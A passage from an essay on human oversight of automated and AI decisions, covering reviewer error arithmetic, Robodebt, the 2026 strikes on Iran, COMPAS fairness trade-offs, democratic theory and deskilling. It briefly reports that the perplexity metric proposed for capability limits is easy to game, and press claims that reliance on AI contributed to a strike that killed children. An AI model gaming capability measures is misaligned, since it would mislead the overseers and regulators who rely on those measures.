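This weakens the case for having officials supervise software that outperforms them. However, people with AI did much better than people without it (0.64). An agency can therefore expect fewer errors if it adds software to its staff's work, but it may get more errors if it adds staff to check good software. The results varied widely between experiments, so neither outcome is certain in a particular office.

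*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 American doctors. Those who could use a language model scored a median of 76% on difficult diagnoses, against 74% for those who could not. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Models have improved a lot since then, so in many tasks the human reviewer is now more likely to perform worse than the model.

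Results can be better when people and machines answer separately. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that compared doctors with five AI models on more than 2,100 cases. The researchers combined the separate diagnoses by a fixed rule, so no doctor saw a model's answer first and then decided whether to accept it. This worked because doctors and models tend to make different mistakes.

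Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real workplaces. Behaviour there can also change over a longer period than a one-hour experiment can capture. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

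Even so, the evidence is strong enough that those who rely on human oversight should have to show that it works. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may use their own judgement, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect of them. He adds that the policies do harm by making faulty software look safe and letting vendors and agencies blame the overseer, whom Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

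Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, before it may adopt the system. The public would then have to review and approve the justification and evidence democratically. This process would be slow, and it could keep a useful tool from claimants while leaving in place a worse human procedure that never had to meet the same requirements. The proposal is easier to defend for decisions that can take away someone's income than for software that sorts the post.

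### Robodebt

Such a public justification would probably have prevented serious harm from Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. The software did simple arithmetic and involved no AI.

Australians on benefits report their income every fortnight, but the tax office had only a yearly total. Robodebt divided that total evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. The tax office's record shows A$13,000 for the year, which averages A$500 a fortnight. The system would therefore count her as having failed to report A$500 a fortnight while claiming.

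Before Robodebt, officials investigated such discrepancies and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the department told people to explain the discrepancy themselves, sometimes years later. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the records, it used the average. A federal judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way was probably unlawful. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaged income did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal and accepted the rulings for the people concerned, but it kept sending letters to everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions of this kind, so few other claimants could learn of them. The government stopped averaging only in November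 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Restoring a human reviewer at the end of the process would not have been enough. The arithmetic was correct but the rule was wrong, so a reviewer who checked each letter against the department's rule would have approved nearly all of them. The people who could see that the rule was wrong had no power to stop the scheme. Carney could cancel the debt in a case he heard, but he could not make the department reconsider the others.

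### The strikes on Iran

Armed forces also promise that a person makes the final decision, often with much less time to make it. In the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One team reviewing 1,000 targets in turn would have had about 86 seconds for each.

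However, the number of reviewers is not public. Fifty teams working in parallel would have had 72 minutes per target, and planners may have approved many of the targets before the war began. The pace of the strikes is a good reason to ask how the reviews worked, but it does not show that reviewers approved targets without checking them.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

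If outdated intelligence was the cause, more time might not have helped, because a reviewer could have spent two hours with an old description of the site and still confirmed the mistake. A recent photograph might have exposed it in a minute. If officers ignored warnings, somebody had the right information but not the power to stop the strike, much as in Robodebt.

### When review adds errors

Even careful reviewers can increase the total number of errors. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 3% of them wrong, which is 300 errors. Reviewers read every decision and correct 40% of the errors, but they also wrongly overturn 2% of the sound decisions. They remove 120 errors and add 194, so the total rises to 374. These numbers are invented but not far-fetched.

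The reviewers correct 120 of the 300 errors and leave 180. They also overturn 194 of the 9,700 sound decisions, which raises the total to 374 errors. They judge 98% of sound decisions correctly, but there are so many sound decisions that the other 2% outnumber the errors they correct.

The break-even point follows from the same reasoning. Let *p* be the share of decisions the software gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of sound decisions that they wrongly overturn. For each decision, reviewers remove *pc* errors on average and add (1 − *p*)*f*. Review reduces errors only if

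*pc* > (1 − *p*)*f*, which is the same as *p* > *f* / (*c* + *f*).

If reviewers correct 40% of the software's wrong decisions (*c*) and wrongly overturn 2% of its correct ones (*f*), review reduces errors only when the software is wrong in more than about 4.8% of cases. At the one-in-ten error rate that Nevada's contract allows, these reviewers would cut the errors in 10,000 cases from 1,000 to 780. If the supplier improved the software's error rate to 1%, the same reviewers would raise the errors from 100 to 258. An agency that keeps its review procedure unchanged as its software improves may therefore end up with reviewers who add more errors than they remove.

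Reviewers can do better by reading fewer cases. Suppose the agency can pick out 1,000 decisions that contain half of the 300 errors. Of these decisions, 15% are wrong, well above the break-even point. The reviewers correct 60 of the 150 errors and wrongly overturn 17 of the 850 sound decisions.

| | No review | Review of all 10,000 | Review of 1,000 flagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software errors that remain | 300 | 180 | 240 |
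| Sound decisions wrongly overturned | 0 | 194 | 17 |
| Total errors | 300 | 374 | 257 |

The improvement comes from the flags rather than the lighter workload. If the agency picked 1,000 cases at random, they would contain only about 30 errors, and total errors would rise slightly to 307. The calculation also assumes that reviewers treat flagged cases like any others. If they took each flag as a sign of a mistake, they would overturn more sound decisions, but review would still help as long as they overturned less than 7% of the sound decisions among flagged cases.

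Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad, which they often are not. Suppose all 10,000 decisions were refusals of benefit. Reviewing all of them would give 120 people money they were owed, but would also pay 194 people who did not qualify. If the agency thought a wrongful refusal was twice as bad as a wrongful payment, reviewing everything would be better than reviewing nothing, but reviewing only the flagged cases would still be best. Reviewing everything would be best only if a wrongful refusal were about three times as bad. A court dealing with criminal convictions might use an even higher ratio. Legislators should set the ratio, because it reflects a judgement about which people the state is more willing to wrong.

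### What improves oversight

The most promising change is to choose more carefully which decisions people review. An agency could flag a decision when two different models disagree, the file is unusual, or the claimant disputes a fact. It should not rely only on the software's own confidence score, which can be high even when the decision is wrong. There is still little evidence that dividing work between people and software helps. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned parts of a task to each in advance, and the average gain (0.22) was too uncertain to rule out chance.

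Checking only selected cases also gives reviewers more time for each one. Checking 10,000 cases for 20 minutes each takes about 3,300 hours, while checking 1,000 for an hour each takes 1,000 hours. Reviewers need that time before the decision takes effect. The Parliament Magazine notes that Uber's test car alerted its driver only 0.2 seconds before it killed Elaine Herzberg, and uses the case to argue for compulsory tests of human oversight. Disagreeing with the software should also take no more effort than agreeing. Nevada could let a referee mark a draft as wrong, give a reason and pass it to a colleague to rewrite. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overriding the software should not harm a reviewer's career, as it easily can if managers judge staff by how many cases they close.

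Reviewers also need information that does not come from the software. A referee could write down a provisional view after the hearing and only then open the draft. This would lose some of the time the tool saves, so an agency might require it only for flagged cases and a random sample of others. Reading the tool's summary of the file is a poor substitute. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, the blogger benjosaur, who builds AI tools in government, gives the example of software that sorts public consultation responses into themes. Officials still choose the policy, but the software influences which concerns they see. A summary that leaves out a doctor's letter could influence a referee in the same way.

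Some faults are visible only to people who can see many cases at once. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes three layers of oversight and illustrates them with software that transcribes job interviews and then rates the applicants. The software makes more transcription errors for some applicants than for others, which can make those applicants' ratings unreliable. A recruiter can ignore a rating and judge the applicant independently, but may see too few interviews to notice a pattern. A second overseer watches the whole system, and a compliance team suggests how to make it fair. Either can switch off the rating software. In Robodebt, people did roughly the recruiter's job, but nobody who knew enough to recognise the pattern could switch the system off.

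The people affected by a decision are often best placed to know that it is wrong. The student with the false debt knew when she had lost her job. But people can appeal only if they know what happened, and TechDispatch (2025) warns that they may not realise that a machine was involved. Many others will pay a debt they do not owe because they are frightened or cannot find old payslips. So an agency should not treat a low number of appeals as proof that its software is accurate. When an appeal exposes a faulty rule, the agency should look for everyone else the rule has harmed, without waiting for them to complain.

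Finally, an agency has to test its reviewers. It can mix files with known errors into their ordinary work to measure how many mistakes they catch. It can also include files that several experienced referees have separately judged to be sound, to measure how many good decisions reviewers wrongly overturn. The second rate is harder to measure. If a reviewer catches 40 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 30% and 50%. But the agency would need well over a thousand sound files to reliably distinguish a reviewer who wrongly overturns 2% of sound decisions from one who overturns 1%, so it would have to pool results across the office. It should also compare the results by claimants' gender and nationality, given what the professionals in Italy and Germany did.

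The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises that experiment, recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Such feedback would help referees, who rarely learn whether a ruling they signed was right.

These tests suit software that gives a person one result at a time, the kind most of the experiments studied. To test human oversight of an agent that clears a backlog over thousands of steps, auditors would have to plant errors along the way, such as a misfiled payslip or an instruction to skip a document, and see whether anyone noticed before the ruling went out.

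## Who should settle disputes about AI

No test of reviewers can show how many wrongful payments an agency should accept to prevent one wrongful refusal. Taxpayers and claimants may disagree about that even if they trust every measurement. The agency still needs one rule for all its cases, so somebody has to choose a rule that many people will think is wrong.

### Deciding politically

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron says people are in the "circumstances of politics" when they feel the need for a common decision but disagree about what it should be (Latham-Gambi, 2020, *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics*). Two philosophers who disagree about whether a machine could be conscious can leave the question open because neither has to act on the answer, but a state must either grant or refuse legal personhood to AI.

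Latham-Gambi also distinguishes disagreement from conflict. Two people who both want the last biscuit have a conflict, but they disagree only if each thinks they have a right to it. A company that opposes a safety rule purely because it would lose sales has a conflict with the public, though it will usually present the conflict as a disagreement.

People decide a dispute politically when they settle it by a public procedure whose result they can contest and later reverse, such as a parliamentary vote. Waldron objects to choosing whichever procedure is most likely to reach the right answer, because disagreement about the right answer is the reason people need a procedure. If privacy campaigners designed a tribunal in which privacy always won, people who cared more about catching fraud would reasonably think it was rigged. Waldron therefore wants people to set aside their views about justice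 when they design institutions. Tossing a coin would meet this requirement and be fair, but Latham-Gambi points out that citizens could not see the result as something they had done together.

Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, says that a society needs settlement "to provide a basis for common action", but that no settlement can end the argument over the issue itself. In his view, there may be a right answer, but reasonable people who take rights seriously can still disagree about it.

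In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, the political theorist Chantal Mouffe (2000) argues that political disagreement should continue. She criticises philosophers such as John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas for believing that free and equal citizens could, under ideal conditions, reason their way to a consensus. In her view, values really do conflict, so every consensus excludes somebody, and presenting it as the result of pure reason hides that exclusion. She wants democracy to turn enemies, whom people try to destroy, into adversaries who accept each other's right to defend opposing ideas. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what it requires, and any compromise between them is temporary. She warns that where parties stop offering real alternatives, people lose interest in politics or turn to conflicts that democratic institutions cannot contain.

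Mouffe explains why disputes should stay open better than she explains how to settle them for the time being, so Waldron is more helpful to a legislator who has to set a figure this year. Both approaches also depend on being able to revisit the decision later. A company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, whereas a parliament can repeal a tax. People who expect to lose permanently have much less reason to accept a vote. This is a good argument for postponing irreversible steps, but the decision to wait is also political, because delay is often what one side wants.

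### A dispute that engineers cannot settle

Some disputes about AI look technical and are not. Journalists at ProPublica studied COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been labelled high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups, since similar shares of the black and white defendants who received it went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that both findings could be true, and that a better program would not have removed the problem. Her proof relates four quantities, each measured within one group:

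- *p*, the base rate, is the share of people who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program labels low-risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom it labels high-risk.

They always satisfy this equation:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

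The equation follows from counting people. In a group of 1,000 where half reoffend, a program with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 labels 70% of the 500 reoffenders high-risk, which is 350 people. They make up 60% of everyone with that label, so about 583 people have it. The other 233 or so are 47% of the 500 people who will not reoffend.

In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.3, 300 people will reoffend and 700 will not. The program labels 350 people as reoffenders, correctly in 210 cases and wrongly in 140. The false positive rate is therefore 140 out of 700, or 20%.

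The label is therefore equally reliable in both groups, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But someone who will never reoffend is more than twice as likely to get the label if they belong to the first group. Any of the three quantities can be made unequal to keep the other two equal:

| What is the same for both groups | What differs | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
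| PPV 60%, FNR 30% | False positive rate | 47% | 20% |
| PPV 60%, FPR 20% | False negative rate | 70% | 30% |
| FPR 20%, FNR 30% | Positive predictive value | 78% | 60% |

The last row assumes a program that judges the first group more accurately than in the other two rows, and an inequality remains. Better engineering makes the gap smaller. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false positive rates would be 10% and about 4%. But the first rate would still be 2.3 times the second, because that ratio depends only on the base rates and stays the same until the program stops labelling anyone wrongly.

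In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With these base rates, if the program's predictions of reoffending were correct equally often for both groups and it missed the same share of reoffenders in each, the false positive rate would be 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The real gap was wider because the program also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders. The base rates are open to dispute because the records include only reoffending that the police discover, and the police may watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.

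Which inequality matters most depends on what happens to the people with the label. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives them longer sentences. If the label added 12 months, people in the example's first group who would not reoffend would serve an average of 3.2 months more than those in the second. If the label brought help with housing instead, the reoffenders the program missed might have more reason to complain. Estimates that Chouldechova cites put the cost of missing a reoffender at anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times the cost of a false alarm. Fairness, she writes, is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Engineers can work out how each option would affect each group, but someone else has to decide which equality to give up.

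### Legislatures, courts and regulators

A legislature is the obvious body to make that choice. Its members can hear from defendants and victims, vote in public, and face voters afterwards, and a later legislature can change the rule. But legislators rarely know they are making such a choice. When they require risk scores to be "fair" without defining the word, they leave the choice to whoever sets the threshold. A group with a high base rate may also be a small minority that loses every vote.

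Courts can help a minority like that, since one person can start a case. Australia's Robodebt scheme stopped averaging incomes only when the government was about to lose in court. Waldron nevertheless opposes letting judges override legislation in a society with a working democracy and a real commitment to rights. He argues that judges disagree about rights as much as everyone else and also settle their disagreements by majority vote, but among perhaps nine unelected people. Bills of rights do not help them much because the wording is too vague to resolve the hard cases. In the COMPAS dispute, for example, a constitutional right to equal treatment is relevant but does not determine whether to equalise the error rates or the reliability of the label.

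Fallon (2008) replies in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review* that some errors are worse than others. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting the innocent is worse, and a society might similarly accept more mistakes overall in order to have fewer violations of rights. If so, it makes sense to give courts a chance to stop a bad law that the legislature has passed. This argument works well when the rights at risk are mostly on one side, as when a state imprisons people on the basis of scores they cannot inspect. It works less well for the choice in the table, where someone could plausibly claim that each option violates their rights.

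Regulators are usually better than legislators or judges at checking facts, such as whether a program's error rates are what its supplier reports. But when their mandate is vague, they have to choose between values while appearing only to apply expertise. A legislature can avoid this by telling the regulator which kind of equality to protect and by letting people challenge the regulator's decisions in court. Delaware's draft bill on AI-run companies would not allow such challenges.

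### Citizens' assemblies and companies

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, usually chosen by lot, who hear from experts, discuss an issue and vote on recommendations, as in France's Citizens' Convention on Climate in 2020. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) discusses the political scientist James Fishkin's 1991 argument that broad participation, serious deliberation and equality are hard to achieve together. A referendum lets everyone take part and counts their votes equally, but most voters will not study technical questions such as false positive rates. An assembly can spend several weekends on these questions, but it leaves out nearly everyone else.

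Members of an assembly do not need campaign donations, and they could probably understand the table above within an hour. But people who disagree with their recommendations cannot vote them out or otherwise hold them to account. An assembly is therefore more useful as an adviser to a legislature, which would have to explain itself publicly if it rejected the advice.

In practice, companies make many of these choices when they train a model or set a threshold. Some say they are democratizing AI, often meaning that they are making it widely available. *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, by Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, begins with a toy laboratory containing real uranium that parents could buy for their children in the 1950s. Owning one gave nobody a say in nuclear policy. Meta and Anthropic have also asked the public for advice, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) treats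 these exercises as first steps. A company can learn from them what people want, but it keeps all its authority if it is free to ignore the advice.

### The case against "democratizing AI"

Others would like the public to take part much more directly in decisions about AI, from its design to its use. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes this for five reasons:

- It rests on weak grounds, because AI does not create the kind of power that calls for democratic legitimation.
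- It duplicates existing institutions.
- It takes a lot of resources, which itself leads to injustice.
- It has moral blind spots and creates new problems.
- It is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it.

Himmelreich wants to keep AI under democratic control by improving the democratic quality of the agencies and officials who carry out collective decisions. For Nevada's appeals tool, this might mean making the benefits agency more accountable to the legislature rather than inviting claimants to help design the software.

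Most of the replies address the objection about weak grounds. In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) explain that Himmelreich thinks demanding forms of participation are justified where there is coercion, a pervasive effect on people's lives, or a shared system of cooperation. He argues that AI adds none of these, because a court coerces people with or without software, and the pervasive effects come from the society that uses the software. Maas and Moreno Inglés answer that people in modern societies cannot opt out of AI, since hospitals, banks and courts all use it, and that this is a form of coercion. They also argue that a technology's effects cannot be separated from those of the society around it.

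This stretches the idea of coercion rather far. People cannot easily opt out of electricity either, and nobody concludes that they should help design electrical transformers. But most countries regulate electricity companies, so the comparison supports some public control. Himmelreich's argument is strongest for software inside a public agency, where courts and legislatures already have authority, and weaker for a private chatbot with a billion users, whose owner may be accountable to hardly anyone for what it tells them.

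In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) defend participation without claiming that it leads to better decisions. They argue that developers must listen to people in order to treat them as equals. They cite a 2019 experiment in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it was fairer, but letting them discuss and change the result did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that discussion may just have shown people that the division was already good. Companies could also exploit the finding by holding pleasant meetings that change nothing, so Wielinga and Buijsman require decision-makers to take what they hear seriously.

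Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that not everyone can take part and would involve representative groups, but they want those groups to have real power, including the power to refuse a system altogether. They think this would require changes to the law and perhaps to who owns AI companies. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reject eight sceptical arguments but accept that democratization may have real drawbacks.

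The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. A committee of former claimants that could veto Nevada's tool would meet the demand for real power. If the legislature had set it up, it would also be the kind of administrative improvement Himmelreich favours. He could still ask whether the money would help claimants more if the agency spent it on hiring referees.

### AI as a mediator

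Software could also help people deliberate without making the decision for them. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Google DeepMind researchers and their colleagues tested a system called the Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in Britain. It worked roughly as follows:

1. Each member of a group wrote down an opinion on a social or political issue.
2. One language model used these opinions to draft several statements of common ground.
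3. A second model predicted how far each member would endorse each draft, and the system chose a draft likely to have broad support.
4. The members criticised that draft, and the system used their criticisms to write a new one.

More than 56% of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, rating them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) adds that the statements made room for dissenting opinions instead of just siding with the majority. The 56% preference is modest, but today's language models are much stronger than those of that time and would probably write better statements.

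The main criticism concerns the system's goal, so better models would not answer it. The same review reports Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to argue as they see fit, and that Habermas himself does not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that designers make political choices when they decide what the system should optimise. A group divided over COMPAS, for example, might endorse the statement that risk scores should treat everyone fairly. The system would then have produced consensus without helping the group choose a row of the table.

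Some other tools show a range of opinions instead of looking for a single statement. *Habermolt* (2026) describes Pol.is, an online platform that makes disagreements visible by grouping people according to how they vote on one another's statements. It also mentions work by Fish and colleagues on choosing several statements that proportionally represent a population's opinions. Mouffe would presumably prefer both to the Habermas Machine, because they show legislators who the adversaries are and what they disagree about.

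Using AI to run a deliberation may also discourage people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a later study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, particularly if they were sceptical about AI. The study did not test how they would judge the AI's actual work. Still, if sceptics decline to join, an AI-mediated assembly on AI policy will consist largely of people who already trust AI, and its conclusions will appear to have more public support than they do.

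*Habermolt* observes that even with an AI mediator, people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and it explores sending AI representatives to deliberate for them. Carnegie Council's *An Ethical Grey Zone* (2024) warns that deliberation between such "digital twins" could deprive people of their influence over society and the benefits of talking to one another. An AI mediator carries a smaller risk, mainly that it will misrepresent someone's opinion in a summary, which that person can notice and correct, whereas someone who sends a representative would not be there to notice. The participants in the 2024 experiment also changed their minds, but a compromise between two AI representatives could leave the people they represent as far apart as before.

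### The proposals of late 2026

In November and December 2026, politicians and company leaders made several proposals about human control of AI. The proposals differed widely on who should have the power to decide.

| Proposal | Who would decide | Whom it would bind | Who could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI leaders' capability limits | AI companies | The companies that agreed | Mainly other companies |
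| Paris Call | Its signatories | Nobody very firmly | Signatories, and critics in public |
| António Guterres's global framework | Governments | Presumably the countries that joined | Governments, and citizens through them |
| Andy Burnham's "Manchester Compact" | Governments | The countries that agreed, and companies if national laws followed | The same |
| California's proposed amendment | State legislators, then voters | The state legislature | Voters, and probably anyone who challenged a law in court |

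According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to cooperate but argued, in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

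Researchers can settle whether perplexity is easy to game, but not how much danger the public should accept in exchange for more capable AI. Under this proposal, the companies that would profit from taking the risk would have the most say in that decision, and any company that did not join the agreement could ignore the limits. The proposal's one real advantage is that companies know their own models and could act within weeks. A legislature could use their agreement as a first draft, then decide for itself what counts as adequate and who checks.

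Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web reported that month that it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A promise this loose is hard to contest, because a company that skipped a test could say that testing had not been appropriate.

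On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to his office. Guterres's proposal has a deadline and could include poorer countries outside the G20, but a smaller group might agree sooner.

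Both plans would have difficulty meeting Waldron's standard. There is no world parliament where the losing side can try again after the next election, and people whose governments do not hold free elections would have almost no way to object. Nearly every government could also endorse "human control" without agreeing on what it requires, since even a border guard with 12 seconds per traveller is in some sense in control. Governments would start to disagree when someone proposed a specific requirement, such as a minimum time per traveller.

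According to Business Quarter, Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. Common rules would make it harder for companies to move to the most permissive country. But British voters have less power over a summit that produces nothing than over a government that passes a bad AI law, which they can vote out. Parliament could pass a bill now and amend it if the G20 agreed on something better.

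KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (2026) describes a bill by California State Senator Christopher Cabaldon that would prevent AI systems from counting as members of the public under the state's laws on transparency and public participation. He says that AI-generated requests and comments are already overwhelming small local governments. The bill would protect people's ability to contest decisions, because officials who have to read thousands of machine-written letters may overlook the few that residents wrote. It would be harder to apply to cases like Southern California's air-quality vote, where the letters arrived under residents' names. Officials would also need to avoid ignoring residents who had used a chatbot to improve their English.

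California Assembly member Maggy Krell wants to amend the state constitution to bar AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. Laws made in violation of the ban would be invalid, but legislators could still use AI for research and analysis. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) reports that she planned to introduce the amendment on 7 December. Two-thirds of each chamber would have to approve it, and then voters would decide.

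Of these proposals, this one has the clearest democratic procedure, and it resembles the Albanian court's principle that using AI cannot change who exercises public power. But Krell has not explained how anyone would establish that AI had made the decision. The law professor Ryan Calo told NPR that such a rule needs to be precise about what it forbids and to whom. Without a clear test, opponents could challenge almost any law whose sponsor had used a chatbot, and judges would have to decide how much thinking a legislator must do.

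The amendment also treats AI differently from older ways of avoiding that thinking. Staff and lobbyists often write bills, and legislators sometimes adopt a lobbyist's text with few changes, as legal experts told NPR. Suppose one legislator introduces a chatbot's draft without reading it, and another does the same with an oil company's draft. The amendment might invalidate the first law but would leave the second in force, although neither legislator really made a decision. If California instead required sponsors to answer detailed questions about their bills in a public hearing, without help, both legislators would have to read their bills.

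## Whether deferring to machines estranges people from their own agency

A legislator who introduces a chatbot's bill without reading it loses no power, since they keep their vote and their office. But if a voter asked why the bill contained a particular clause, the legislator would have to look it up, just as the voter would. Some philosophers would call this alienation, because the bill carries the legislator's name without expressing anything they decided. Critics of technology use the word freely, so it needs a definition that doesn't apply to everyone who relies on machines.

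### What alienation means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alienation* defines alienation as a problematic separation between a self and something that properly belongs with it. In its example of a harmless separation, a Spanish architect takes no interest in the constitutional ties between New Zealand and the island of Niue. If she stopped caring about buildings, the separation would be a problem, because architecture is her life's work.

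The encyclopedia calls alienation subjective when people feel estranged, and objective when something cuts them off from an important activity, whether or not they mind. A referee who signs a program's drafts all day might be happy with the job, so a job satisfaction survey could not rule out objective alienation.

According to *Alienation Redux*, Karl Marx extended the idea of alienation from philosophy, religion and politics to economic production. Marx, in *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, argues that wage labour estranges workers from four things:

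- **What they make.** The product belongs to someone else, and the more the workers produce, the stronger that person becomes. Their own labour confronts them "as a power independent of the producer".
- **The work itself.** They do it because they have to, and feel at home only when they stop.
- **Their human nature.** Marx thinks free and conscious activity is what distinguishes people from animals, but wage labour reduces it to a way of staying alive.
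- **Other people.** Workers see everyone else through the same relationship of master and servant that governs their own work.

Marx asks who holds this alien power over the worker. He rules out gods and nature, and concludes it can only be other people. By the same reasoning, an official who says "the system" refused a claim is under the power of whoever bought the software, chose its settings or profits from it.

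Someone who rejects Marx's theory of human nature can also reject his diagnosis of alienation. The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi tries to explain alienation without such a theory. She describes it as "a relation of relationlessness", in the translation used by *Entfremdung*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Alienated people are still connected to their acts, roles and institutions, but they fail to make them their own. One of her examples is an academic who feels he has lost control over the course of his life.

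On Jaeggi's account, taking advice is not alienating in itself, because people can make a decision their own by examining the advice and adopting it. Its main weakness is that it concentrates on individuals and neglects the social causes of their condition, as both the encyclopedia and the review point out. For example, a referee who has to sign 200 drafts by Friday needs fewer drafts, and a change of attitude won't help much. Marx explains that situation better because he would look for its social causes, including who set the deadline.

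Deferring to machines could estrange people from their own agency by making them less skilled at deciding, weakening their sense of responsibility, or making human choices look like facts that no one made. These harms can occur separately. For example, a doctor who has become worse at reading scans may still feel responsible for every mistake.

### Losing the skill to decide

People lose skills they stop practising. If software handles most cases, officials get less practice and fewer chances to discover their own mistakes. They become less sure of themselves and accept more of the software's suggestions, which leaves them with even less practice. Managers may also stop hiring trainees, because the software does the simple work that trainees used to learn from.

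Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, distinguish losing a skill from losing the sense of when to trust one's own judgement. They argue that AI makes the second problem worse because it rarely gives warning that it is failing. Someone digging with a broken shovel can see and feel the break, but a wrong answer from a language model looks much like a right one. If officials can't tell when the software is failing, they won't know when their decisions have stopped serving their own aims.

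Buijsman and his colleagues make a philosophical argument and support it with other people's studies. In one, auditors who had worked mainly with decision-support software were less able to do audit tasks than others with similar experience. In another, students using an AI tool wrote better comments on one another's work, but their comments became shorter and vaguer once the researchers removed the tool. The students may never have had the skill, so the second study is better evidence that AI can stop people from learning than that it makes them forget.

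*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known evidence that experts lose skill, a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared procedures done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were all experienced. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards.

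The drop is large enough to matter to patients, but the software may not have caused it. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, and the patients in the later months may have had fewer growths. The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost a skill or were paying less attention when the software was off.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such drop in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their figures are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

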